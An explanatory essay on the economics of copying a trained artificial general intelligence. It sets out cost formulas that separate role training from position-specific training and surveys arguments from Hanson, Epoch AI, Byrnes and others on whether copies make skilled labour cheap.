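# Is copying a trained artificial general intelligence cheap if every role needs its own training?

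## What is copied, and what it costs to put a copy to work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, nearly any intellectual job a person can do. It would be software, so its owner could copy it like any other file. Many economists and AI researchers infer that once one AGI exists, skilled work will cost little more than the computers it runs on. Others reply that identical untrained copies would not be enough, however clever they were. They argue that a company needs workers in different roles, such as a payroll accountant, a purchasing manager and somebody to handle complaints, and that each has to learn the job, which usually takes up the time of colleagues who already know it. The disagreement is about how much of what a worker needs to know is copied with the software, and how much somebody must teach again wherever a copy goes to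 work.

### How much an AGI knows on its first day

The answer depends partly on what AGI means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, lists several definitions. The one in OpenAI's founding charter refers to "most" economically valuable work, without specifying which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". Another, common in surveys of experts, requires a system that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Neither definition specifies whether the system can do a profession from the start or must first learn it.

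*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence into four families: those that count the tasks a system can do, those based on whether it can transfer its abilities to new tasks, those that list component abilities, and those that name one underlying mechanism. The paper objects that counting tasks ignores what the tasks cost. Definitions based on transfer have a different gap, which matters more here. They leave unclear whether a system still counts as general if its owners must fine-tune it (train it further for a narrower purpose), or even retrain it completely, before it can do a new job.

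Two definitions of AGI from October 2025 differ on whether it includes the skills needed for particular jobs. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score it on ten equally weighted abilities drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing, such as general knowledge, reasoning and working memory, and expressly leave out specialised know-how of economic value. An AI could get a perfect score and, like a bright new graduate, still have to learn its job. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. By this definition, AGI doesn't exist until someone has worked out how to build, for example, a competent AI accountant.

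Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether "an AGI" needs training for a job, because one of them already counts that training as part of making the AGI. Some of the disagreement may be only about this definition. The rest is about money, so it helps to know what copying involves.

### Training a model, duplicating it, running it

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very long chains of simple arithmetic. At each step, the computer multiplies incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is gibberish. During training, the developer runs the network on an enormous number of examples, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds reward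 good answers and penalise bad ones. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, running for weeks or months. The result is a file of weights that contains everything the model learned in training.

Duplicating the model means copying the file to another machine. This takes some storage and network traffic, but doesn't require repeating any of the training.

Running the model is a third process, in which the operator loads the weights into the memory of suitable chips, feeds in text, and pays for the computation behind every word of output. Each AI worker run this way is a copy, or instance, and many copies can run from the same weights. Putting an extra copy to work therefore takes more hardware and electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper mainly about catastrophic risk, that a trained model can be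 put to work in a new place without repeating its training, but that every instance still needs computation, memory, energy, communication and maintenance. They add that useful work may also depend on local information, specialised tools and permissions, so the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can get done.

Local information usually reaches a copy through its context, the text and data it receives while it works, such as instructions, manuals and last month's correspondence, rather than through its weights. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a model can respond quite differently to new context while its weights stay unchanged, much as a thermostat reacts to the weather without learning anything. When the session ends, the weights hold no trace of the context, though the surrounding software may save notes and supply them again next time.

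Those notes are files too, so copying them is as cheap as copying the weights. But much of the on-the-job experience they record is of no use anywhere else.

### The accountant who does not know the books

An accountant who joins a furniture maker already knows double-entry bookkeeping, how to spread the cost of a machine over its life, and what the tax office requires. She will have to learn, partly by asking and partly by making mistakes, that the firm has two suppliers called Miller and pays only one of them at sixty days, that the warehouse enters returns a week late, and that the sales director's expenses need a second signature because of something that happened years ago.

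"Accountant" is a role, a kind of job that many workers can hold. The accountant's job at the furniture maker is a position. Role training happens once, and every copy filling the role shares it. Somebody must repeat position training for each position, because what the worker learns is useful only there. Each human must go through both kinds, so a second accountant has to take the bookkeeping course too. Copyable workers need that course only once, but they still need position training, such as learning about the two Millers. If a bakery used a copy of the furniture maker's AI accountant, including its notes, it would get an excellent accountant that remembered the furniture maker's suppliers instead of the bakery's.

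Some knowledge falls in between. If the furniture maker has fifty seats in its accounts department, the copies in those seats can share what they all need to know about the firm, but no copies outside can use it. The cost works like that of role training, except that it is spread over only fifty copies.

With either kind of training, instruction may be the smaller part of the cost. A learner also takes up a supervisor's time, produces less than an experienced worker, and makes mistakes that somebody has to find and fix. The total should include these indirect training costs.

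### The cost of one filled position

Suppose that n copies fill the same role, each in a position of its own. Training for the role costs T, once. Training for a position costs s, and all n positions need it. Keeping a copy at work costs r per year. The training stays useful for L years, after which the tax code, the software or the firm has changed so much that somebody must start over. Over those L years the whole group costs

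nrL + T + ns.

Dividing by n positions and by L years gives the cost of one filled position for one year:

**c = r + T/(nL) + s/L**

The formula omits the cost of duplicating the file because it is negligible beside the other terms. It also omits what the developer originally spent on the AGI, because that money is already spent when anyone decides whether to fill one more position. The developer will want to recover it and may set prices accordingly, but that doesn't change what it costs to supply the additional worker.

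The number of copies that share a role's training, n, affects only each copy's share of the training cost. Doubling n halves that share, which approaches zero as n grows. The term s/L doesn't depend on n, so it is the same whether there are ten AI accountants in the world or ten million.

It is also easy to get n wrong, because it counts only the copies in one role, not all the copies that exist. If a million copies are spread over ten thousand roles, an average of a hundred copies share the training for each role. The size of n therefore depends heavily on how narrowly roles are defined. It is huge if all accountants count as one role, but may be quite small if accountants for Dutch shipping firms count as a separate role.

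Using a single L is a simplification. Knowledge of tax law and knowledge of the two Millers need not go stale at the same rate, and a careful user of the formula would give each its own lifetime. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case in which the second lifetime is very short. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote, scored 57% overall on their scale but zero on storing new long-term memories. They call this a form of "amnesia", since the AI has to learn its context again in every interaction. If so, L for position training is the length of a session. Users can supply saved notes, but the model must then process them every time, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider computationally demanding and unsuitable for work that builds on weeks of context. Part of s then becomes part of r. Such a model lacks continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience on the job without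 loss of earlier skills.

### Hanson's wage statement

The formula extends a sentence by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has written about copyable workers since a 1994 essay. Hanson's workers are "ems", short for brain emulations: computer models of particular human brains, accurate enough to behave as the originals would. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview on the Gizmodo site, Hanson says what happens to pay once people can make em computers quickly and in large numbers. Competition pushes pay in any line of work down to the sum of three amounts: what it costs to hire and power the hardware for a single em, an equal share of the bill for teaching an em that work (the bill "divided by the number of trained copies"), and a premium just big enough to bring a second capable em into the contest. In symbols:

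w = r + T/n + p

The formula for c differs from Hanson's sentence in three ways. First, it leaves out p, the premium a seller can charge when rivals are few, because that is part of labour's price but not its cost. The premium may not be small. If one company owns the only well-trained AI accountant, its customers will pay more than c. Second, the formula divides the training term by L, because a wage is an amount per year while training is a lump sum, and Hanson's sentence doesn't specify the period over which the copies pay it off. Third, it adds s/L, which has no counterpart in Hanson's sentence. "You could train one to be a good lawyer," Hanson tells io9, and then make a billion copies who are all good lawyers. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether each copy knows its client's affairs, and s is the cost of teaching a copy those affairs.

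Statements about copying ems also apply to an AGI that was not scanned from a brain. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson 2012) makes the same point about robots in general before turning to emulations. Each person takes a whole childhood and youth to train, whereas a robot, like software, can be trained once and then copied millions of times. The parallel is looser for learning. An em is a human mind and would learn the ways of a new office as people do. An AGI of another design might learn them much better or hardly at all, so s is less uncertain for ems than for the systems that companies are now building.

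Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* also helps specify r. It models an economy as a range of jobs or roles that either humans or machines can fill. In the simplest version, the price of a machine worker is the price of its computer, and competition sets its yearly earnings at that price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computers are getting cheaper. An owner must earn this much to be no worse off for buying now instead of waiting. Energy and upkeep are extra. So r falls when hardware gets cheaper, but the training terms fall only to the extent that training consists of computing, because cheaper hardware doesn't lower the cost of a human supervisor's time.

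### Which term each side thinks is large

People who expect cheap labour from AGI think r makes up nearly all of c, and several recent economic models assume this. In *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), firms rent machines at r per unit and can copy them without limit, while each type of human worker is in fixed supply. All the machines have the same abilities. Firms in the model cannot train a copy in a second trade, and they do not have to pay for a newcomer's first months. Restrepo assumes that every kind of work requires a fixed amount of computing power, and concludes that human wages end up tied to the cost of the computing that would replace the workers. Restrepo also assumes that AI systems need no human input, guidance or effort to do their tasks, which rules out supervision.

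Banerjee and Singh (2026) come closer to the full formula in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*. Their cost for each AI worker includes a share T/n of the developer's one-time training cost, a running cost, and an amount that rises with the capability the job demands and the number of management layers in the organisation. (They add T/n, a lump sum, to costs per unit of time, which works only if a deployment lasts one such unit. This is why the formula above includes L.) T/n approaches zero as deployments increase, and they count this among the main economic differences between AI and people. They also include a cost for risk, including the risk of unreliable work, but their cost equation has no separate term for training that must be repeated for each new position.

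None of these models is designed to measure s, so its absence from them is not evidence that it is small. Anyone who claims that copies are cheap needs a separate argument that s is small, for instance that an AGI would read all of a firm's records in an afternoon and need little else.

The other side thinks the training terms are large, and there are two ways to argue this. One is to say that roles are so numerous and specialized that n stays low, which keeps T/(nL) from approaching zero. Another is to accept that T/(nL) goes to zero and rely on s/L alone. If much of the knowledge a job requires exists only where the job is done, or if that knowledge soon goes out of date, every copy is costly to put to work no matter how many others there are.

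## The case that one trained AGI makes all later ones cheap

The argument that copies are cheap is older than the AI systems people now apply it to. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) guessed that people might learn to copy minds before they learned to design them. He called the copied minds "uploads", and in later work "ems".

Hanson writes that uploads "do not need to be raised to adulthood and then trained in some profession". If someone paid for the manufacturing, their number could grow as fast as factories made computers and artificial bodies for them.

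Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more of her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her possessions, her spouse and her job, so the copy will start with only what is in its head. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough as a contract lawyer to have a life worth living. She may agree even if the copy must borrow the price of its own computer and body. While wages stay above the level she would accept, more copies are worth making, and each one pushes wages down a little. A few uploads who think this way are enough to bring the pay of all contract lawyers down to roughly the lowest wage that any one of them will accept. A large share of the profession would then be copies of the person who accepts that wage.

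The original keeps her *job*, so her copy has the role of contract lawyer but no position, and it will have to learn a new firm's clients and habits. Hanson acknowledges that every job is a little different and takes time to learn. A fast upload might read the books quickly, but "for most jobs most learning comes from watching and working with co-workers". Most of those co-workers would at first be humans working at ordinary speed, so there might be little point in paying for faster hardware.

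Hanson gives this as a reason why the labour market would absorb uploads gradually, not as a lasting cost. He expects the problem of speed to ease once uploads work mostly with one another and settle on a faster pace. That would shorten the wait, but it wouldn't obviously make the learning cheaper, because a copy that needs six months of experience needs the same amount of computing whether it gets through that experience in half a year or an afternoon.

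If no upload had learned a profession, investors would lend a copy the money to learn it, provided the expected wage covered the loan. Hanson compares the result to the software business, in which the first unit is expensive and the rest are nearly free. Sellers would charge well above the cost of an extra copy to recover the cost of training, and a family of copies might agree to limit its numbers to keep the price up. Hanson also says that an upload might become less able to learn after some hundreds or thousands of years of experience, in which case investors would train an earlier backup instead.

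### The argument in six premises

Most later versions leave out the brain scanning and keep the economics. They come to something like this:

1. Developers build one AI system with roughly human abilities. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 blog post, supposes that it "can do anything a human working remotely from a computer could do".
2. Copying the system is quick and, according to Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, has no cost beyond access to hardware.
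3. A copy starts with everything the original has learned. A human baby, by contrast, remembers nothing of what its parents knew, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.
4. Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over every copy they run. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, list this among the advantages of AI workers over human ones.
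5. The hardware that trained the system can run a great many copies of it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects "millions" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).
6. Extra copies do extra work. With twice as many computers you can run two instances, the researcher Carl Shulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, and they "can do two different jobs".

So once there is one AGI, the next worker costs only the computing it uses.

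Sotala argues that digital minds avoid the time and expense of raising a person and preparing them for work. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to estimates available in 2012, and many kinds of work require several more years of preparation.

Sotala and Bostrom also suggest that digital minds could pass skills to each other as files, which would replace the long "training and mentorship" that Bostrom says biological brains need. Sotala says this would work only to the extent that a skill can be separated from the rest of the mind as a module. Bostrom says the minds would need a common format for their memories, which the first brain emulations would not have. Duplicating a whole mind avoids both problems because the skill is copied along with the rest of the mind that learned it.

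### Workers as something an economy can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times as fast as rich economies do now. One of their arguments depends directly on cheap copies. However rich a country gets, it can't order more human workers from a factory. If AI systems can replace workers, it can. People invest part of their income in AI workers, who produce more income, part of which pays for more AI workers. In the paper's simplest model, with no technical progress at all, growth passes 30% a year if

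cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7).

They estimate the left side at $15,000, based on the hardware prices of the time and a best guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. If people save 20% of their income, the right side is also about $15,000, so the condition just holds. If the brain does ten times as many operations, they say, growth this fast looks unlikely at those prices, though they expect hardware to keep getting cheaper.

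The cost of an AI worker in this inequality covers computing and electricity, so any money spent preparing each worker for its particular job would have to be added to the left side. A saving rate of 20% leaves no money for this. At 30%, the limit rises to about $27,000, which leaves $12,000 per worker. Even that may be too high, because the $15,000 cost per worker appears to cover only one year. The paper's footnote assumes a $30,000 chip, $30,000 of energy and three years of use, which puts the cost of a worker that lasts three years closer to $37,000.

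Erdil and Besiroglu check what happens if investment in AI workers takes a few years to become productive, and find that growth is only slightly slower. That is a fair reply to the objection that copies would need time to learn their jobs, but it doesn't address the objection that the learning would also cost money.

People who make this case see a second benefit in training once. A thousand human hires will vary in diligence, intelligence and communication skill, whereas an employer who wants a thousand AI workers can try out several systems and copy the best.

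### Why doubling the chips might more than double the output

Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Train once, deploy many*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, that AI workers have an advantage of scale that human workers can't have, because many copies can share the cost of one training run. If a training run costs a billion dollars and produces ten million copies, the cost is $100 per copy. Nobody could spend a billion dollars on educating one human and hope to get it back.

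Let X be the computing spent on training a model and I the computing spent on running it, and let f(X, I) be the output. The article makes two assumptions:

- Twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much, so f(X, I) = g(X) · I, where g(X) measures how productive the training has made each unit of running.
- Developers can trade one kind of computing for the other. If they divide the training by some number x, they can make up for it by multiplying the running by xᵃ, so f(X, I) = f(X/x, I·xᵃ).

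Several existing techniques make this trade possible. Developers can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on a bigger model's answers, which takes more compute at the start and less for every later answer. They can also do the reverse by letting a model reason at length, or by having it produce many answers and picking the best. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *a* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

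The second assumption holds for any x, so choose x = X. That gives f(X, I) = f(1, I·Xᵃ), and by the first assumption this equals g(1) · I · Xᵃ. Since g(1) is just a fixed number, output is proportional to

**I · Xᵃ**

Doubling both kinds of computing therefore multiplies output by 2 · 2ᵃ, which is four when a = 1. The worked example in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* starts with 10²⁶ operations for training and as many for running. Doubling either amount alone doubles the output, because more running computing provides twice as many copies and more training computing makes each copy better. Doubling both uses twice as much computing in total and yields four times the output.

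Developers can trade training for running only within limits, which in practice span a few orders of magnitude, according to the article. It then shows that this limited range is enough for output to grow faster than computing. Suppose a developer divides the training by h and multiplies the running by hᵃ, which leaves output unchanged. If the developer then divides the running by h¹⁺ᵃ, output falls by the same factor, because it is proportional to running. Training and running are now each 1/h of their original amounts, and output is 1/h¹⁺ᵃ of its original amount. In reverse, h times the computing gives more than h times the output, with the ratio of training to running unchanged. The gains still stop at some point, because any product must require some minimum amount of computing and further training must eventually stop helping.

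If the AI workers make chips, those chips can run more AI workers, which make still more chips. In the article's toy economy, every doubling of the stock of chips leads to a doubling of accumulated training, which multiplies the growth rate by 2ᵃ. Growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

The relevant assumption for training costs is that twice as many copies produce twice as much. It can hold even if copies need some training for their positions. If every copy spends its first month reading the firm's files, each uses a bit more computing, but twice the computing still produces twice the work. The assumption fails if new copies also need something that chips can't supply, such as the attention of a human who knows how the firm works. Human attention then becomes the scarce input, and doubling the chips alone doesn't double output.

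### Copying the whole team

Hanson mentions in one sentence of *If Uploads Come First* that people who work well together might be copied together, as "team families". Patel gives this idea a much larger role in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay developed with Erdil and Besiroglu. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

Patel imagines Google with a million AI software engineers, each the equivalent of Jeff Dean or Noam Shazeer, two of the company's most celebrated engineers, with "skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". (Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but can't easily put into words.) Because thousands of copies would share the cost, Google could afford to give them more education than a human could fit into a lifetime, including detailed knowledge of every system and piece of code the company relies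 on. Some copies would specialize. Patel suspects complex skills and tacit knowledge take up a lot of room in a model, while plain facts take up so little that almost every copy could keep them all.

The firm could then copy successful groups. Patel's examples include the early staff of SpaceX and the "Traitorous Eight", the engineers who left William Shockley's laboratory in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor. A thousand copies of such a team could each work on a different project. Copies of one chief executive could replace all of Google's middle managers, so that those who review code and those who answer customers have the same idea of what the company is for.

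Copying a whole team is a better answer to the training problem than copying individuals. Much of what a newcomer has to learn is about colleagues, such as who knows what, whose estimates are always too optimistic, and who needs to hear bad news early. A copied team already knows this about its own members, and the more of an organisation you copy, the less its members have to learn about each other. However, the copy doesn't include a new project's customers, suppliers or regulators. A duplicate of the early SpaceX team would know how to work together but would still have to find out what its new customer wanted.

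A similar concession appears in the essay's discussion of what would protect one automated firm from another. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or copy someone just as skilled, and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it. So there would still be knowledge that a company couldn't get by copying skilled workers.

Patel writes of an engineer as good as Dean that "the marginal copy costs pennies." That price covers duplicating the file but not running it, and Patel suggests in the same essay that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive alone.

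### How many copies a training run could become

The hardware for so many copies would already exist, because the developer needs a big cluster to train the first AGI and the cluster is free for other work when training ends. Running an instance takes only a few dozen chips, according to Epoch AI, compared with the tens of thousands used for training.

The usual calculation divides the computing that went into training by the computing that one copy needs per second. Cold Takes has the best-known example. Karnofsky used a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needed for human-level AI partly from the computing done by the brain. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that a copy working at human speed would need 10¹⁴ a second:

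10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years.

With as much computing as the training took, the developer could run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky put this at 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The figure measures the total amount of work. The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. *How large of an army could you make*, a forum post with a similar calculation, guesses 60 days. A cluster that can do 10³⁰ operations in 60 days could run about 1.9 billion of Karnofsky's copies at once. All this assumes that the developer still has the cluster when training ends, or can afford to rent as much computing again.

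Both results depend on how much computing power one copy needs, and nobody knows that to within a factor of a hundred. The forum post assumes 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times Karnofsky's number, which reduces the 300 million years to 300,000. The post's 80% confidence interval for the amount of work spans three to six orders of magnitude, depending on the year AGI arrives.

The calculation can be redone with existing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, the standard unit for such comparisons, at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu put an H100's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and assume that it achieves 40% of this in use. At that rate, the whole fleet performs about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations a second.

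| Operations per second for one copy | Years of work from a 10³⁰-operation training run | Copies on all of OpenAI's end-2025 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 317 million | 27 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 2.7 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 317,000 | 27,000 |

The bottom row is the staff of one large company. The top row is more people than work in most countries.

Another method is based on what current models can do rather than on the brain. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that OpenAI could deploy tens of millions, counting only the hardware it uses to run models. They call the calculation speculative, and it covers only tasks that AI could already do when they wrote in October 2025.

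Near-term forecasts give similar numbers, but with much faster workers. Amodei expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed, which is as much thinking as 50 million copies would do at human speed. Amodei adds that the physical world or other software may respond too slowly to keep such workers busy, a problem Hanson's uploads also had with their human co-workers.

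These estimates mostly count arithmetic, but memory also limits how many copies can run. All the copies on a machine can share one set of weights, but each needs its own memory for its context. A copy that keeps months of a firm's correspondence in context needs much more memory than one that answers a single question, so fewer fit on the same chips. Estimates of how many copies can run will therefore be too high if they assume workers who know nothing about their employer and the job needs workers who know a lot, unless somebody finds a way to store that knowledge that uses less memory.

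### Where the argument assumes that the job is already learned

Two of the six premises hold regardless of what the AGI knows. Copying a file is cheap whether it contains an expert or a beginner, and every copy of an expert is an expert in the same thing. The hardware estimates are unreliable for other reasons, but they too cover only how many copies can run, not how many are ready to start work.

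The premise that one AI system has human abilities could mean that it can already do most jobs or only that it can learn them. A human working remotely from a computer could do nearly any office job, but mostly after learning it. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critical discussion of Karnofsky's post, summarises his assumption as an AI that is useful in a broad range of jobs and spreads quickly. For an AI that can learn these jobs to become useful in them soon, somebody has to pay for its training or show that the training costs almost nothing.

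Defenders have a strong reply, which is that developers could pay for all role training in advance. Suppose the economy has ten thousand roles, and preparing an AI for each costs $10 million. The total is $100 billion, but spread over 27 million copies it is about $3,700 each. If these made-up figures are roughly right, the variety of roles is not a major obstacle to cheap labour. Patel's engineers with doctorates in every relevant field are an extreme case of the same idea.

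Position training is harder to pay for in advance. Patel's engineers know Google's code because somebody has taught it to them, and that cost is spread over a million copies. A bakery with one AI accountant has no other copies to spread the cost over, so Patel's example of one of the largest companies in the world makes local knowledge look cheaper than it would be for most employers.

The most doubtful premise is Shulman's claim that the second instance can do a different job. If the first instance has learned to manage a particular machine, its copy can manage that machine, but not necessarily a different one. Shulman also compares AI with Windows, which anyone can copy as many times as they need, but Windows works without information about the particular office where it is used.

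How much this matters depends on what a copy needs to learn its position. Suppose each of the 27 million copies in the top row of the table spends three months out of every two years learning. If that takes only the copy's own time, an eighth of the workforce is in training at any moment, the other 24 million are at work, and the argument that copies are cheap is almost unaffected. If each copy also needs forty hours of a human colleague's time, training all of them once takes more than a billion human hours, equivalent to about 600,000 people working full time for a year. Patel came to think that learning on the job was a bigger obstacle than the essay on automated firms implies.

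## The case that each role has to be trained for separately

A company can't staff every department with copies of an AGI trained as an accountant. It could start with several copies of an AGI that knows none of the jobs, but each would have to learn a different one, with all the indirect training costs of a beginner. Suppose that settling one copy into its job takes 100 hours of colleagues' time at $60 an hour. That costs $6,000, whether the copy's computer costs $15,000 a year or $150. If every copy needs this, cheaper chips can't push the price of skilled labour below some minimum.

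A firm with many AI workers might be able to have experienced copies supervise new ones, so that the $6,000 for supervision becomes a computing cost. But a firm taking on its first AI worker would have only human colleagues to supervise it.

Nobody seems to have made the whole argument in one place. Hanson made part of it in 1994, when he wrote that people learn most jobs from their co-workers. Other parts appear in forum comments, newsletters and forecasts, often by people who wanted to know when AGI would arrive rather than what it would cost.

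### A thousand von Neumanns

The mathematician John von Neumann also did important work in physics, economics and computer design, and writers on AI often use him as an example of a mind worth copying. In an exchange of comments on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that if engineers could run something like the human brain's algorithms on a chip, the result would be a civilisation of billions of von Neumanns who could clone themselves instantly and think much faster than people do.

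A critic replied that a group of identical von Neumanns would not be much use until they had retrained, because groups of people can do more than individuals when their members specialise. With a thousand von Neumanns, it would be wasteful for every one to catch up on all of modern mathematics, physics and economics, so most should go into separate fields, and retraining them would take money and time.

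Byrnes agreed that copies would have things to learn. Von Neumann couldn't use SQL, the standard language for searching databases, because he died before it was invented, but Byrnes argued that he would have picked it up quickly and probably become extremely good at it. Byrnes thinks intelligence is mainly the ability to figure out things you don't yet know how to do, and that people go wrong by treating it as already knowing how. A copy that wanted to build a chemical factory could make a dozen more copies. One could spend a few months becoming an expert in chemical engineering while others learned accounting and industrial automation. Byrnes added that nobody would really have to wait for a copy to learn accounting, since a snapshot of an AGI that had already learned it would be on sale. If the copies turned out to be inherently bad at something, developers could train a new AGI with a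 slightly different design.

By the end, their positions were close. The critic agreed that copies could specialise, but still argued that this would add costs, which neither of them estimated, and a significant delay. Byrnes answered that a delay of a few years would hardly matter, though he would reconsider if it were centuries.

The remark in brackets is the part of the reply that most damages the critic's argument. The critic argued from differences between workers inside one organisation, but the price of labour depends on whether workers in different organisations need separate training. If a million companies each need a payroll accountant, a purchasing manager and a complaints handler, that could mean three courses of training for three million workers, because the copies can diverge in the same way in every company. So the division of labour shows only that somebody must pay T, the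 cost of role training, once for each role.

### How long it takes to make an expert

One reason to expect a large T is that people take so long to train. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), a forecasting contest entry, estimates a 0.4% chance that AI will be doing nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. It multiplies the probabilities of ten things that all have to happen. One of them, to which it gives 40%, is that somebody finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans.

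Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that people learn almost everything important by trying something, seeing how it turns out and trying again. Learning complex work this way takes about thirty years from birth. A faster computer speeds up learning only if computation is causing the delay. An AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés, improving its technique after each one, still has to wait for the oven a hundred times. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that even if developers built an AI that learned as well as a person, AI chemists and lawyers might not be ready until 2073.

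They also listed ways around the problem. Developers could build realistic simulations of jobs, or record people at work on a huge scale and hope that training on the recordings would produce a "collegiate" AGI that could pick up advanced tasks quickly. They could also have many agents practise at once and pool the results in a shared model. This would waste some experience, because many agents would make the same mistake before the shared model was updated.

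The forecast has held up poorly for work that is mainly reading, writing and calculating. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In the autumn of 2026, a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours and without a thirty-year apprenticeship. But the point about soufflés still holds for jobs where the feedback comes from an oven, a patient or a planning committee.

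Slow learning also needn't make each worker expensive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that copies of an AI that has finished high school could go to college in nearly any subject, with one copy in each. Suppose that school takes 18 years, a first degree 4 and a doctorate 5, and that the economy needs 400 kinds of specialist, 20 in each of 20 subjects. Teaching 400 separate minds takes 400 × 27 = 10,800 years of study. If one mind goes to school, 20 copies of it take degrees and 400 copies of those graduates take doctorates, the total is 18 + 80 + 2,000 = 2,098 years. After that, the developer can make as many copies of each specialist as anyone wants.

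Only one part of their account implies a cost for every copy. They write that once an AI has a doctorate in medicinal chemistry, a drug company could deploy hundreds of copies to "acclimatize to their new roles". A footnote describes what that might involve. The copy has to listen and ask questions while a manager explains the policy for restocking the shelves, and the manager can't talk any faster to a computer than to a person.

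### Paying for one job at a time

In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), the economist David Hugh-Jones argues that the early success of language models misled people about T. Developers train these models mostly by having them predict the next word of a text. Because the internet has text about nearly everything, the models got fairly good at many subjects at once. Hugh-Jones argues that to improve further, they need reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward for success. In October 2025 he estimated that reinforcement learning made up 1% or less of all training, because tasks with right and wrong answers are scarce and expensive to create.

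Practice is also much more specific to each job than reading is. Books about plumbing and actuarial science are both text, but practising to be a plumber is nothing like practising to be an actuary. Hugh-Jones therefore expects "a slow grind" in which AI masters one field after another. He proposes distinguishing "cognitive AGI", which can reason and learn as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person. Hendrycks and colleagues defined something like cognitive AGI, and Restrepo defined something like economic AGI.

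Developers already pay for training job by job. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), invertedpassion describes an industry that divides the economy into sectors, then into smaller and smaller pieces, and hires an expert to build a practice environment for each. One piece might be cross-border leveraged buyouts, in which investors borrow heavily to buy a company in another country. The expert supplies the documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and the leading AI companies buy thousands of these environments. The blogger puts the industry at $10 billion and thinks it could reach $100 billion in a few years.

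A critic of cheap copies would predict roles this narrow. Whether they make each copy expensive depends on how many copies there are. On the assumptions used earlier, OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could run from 27,000 to 27 million copies. Spending $10 billion on training comes to about $370 per copy with 27 million copies, but $370,000 with 27,000, in which case training would cost more than the hardware. Both figures are too high, since several companies buy these environments and the cost is spread over all their copies.

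Byrnes suspects that developers won't always need to teach this way. In a later LessWrong discussion, he considered an AI that runs a restaurant. People who work with current models tend to imagine training it on emails and files from many successful restaurant owners, or in a simulated restaurant, but no human owner has ever learned the business like that. Byrnes says that eight billion people share basically one brain design, and any of them who wants to do industrial design can just figure it out. He expects the same of a future AGI. Another commenter thought the difference wouldn't matter much as long as the special training was quick and cheap. Byrnes answered that it often isn't, and that it is sometimes impossible because the data don't exist.

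Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, bases an argument on those missing data. Programmers have left their actual work on the internet, so a model that learns to predict code learns to program. Negotiators and managers have mostly left descriptions and advice. Reed says training a model on that is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, getting models to write code as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most jobs now lack data in the same way, and better learning methods don't help much when there is nothing to learn from.

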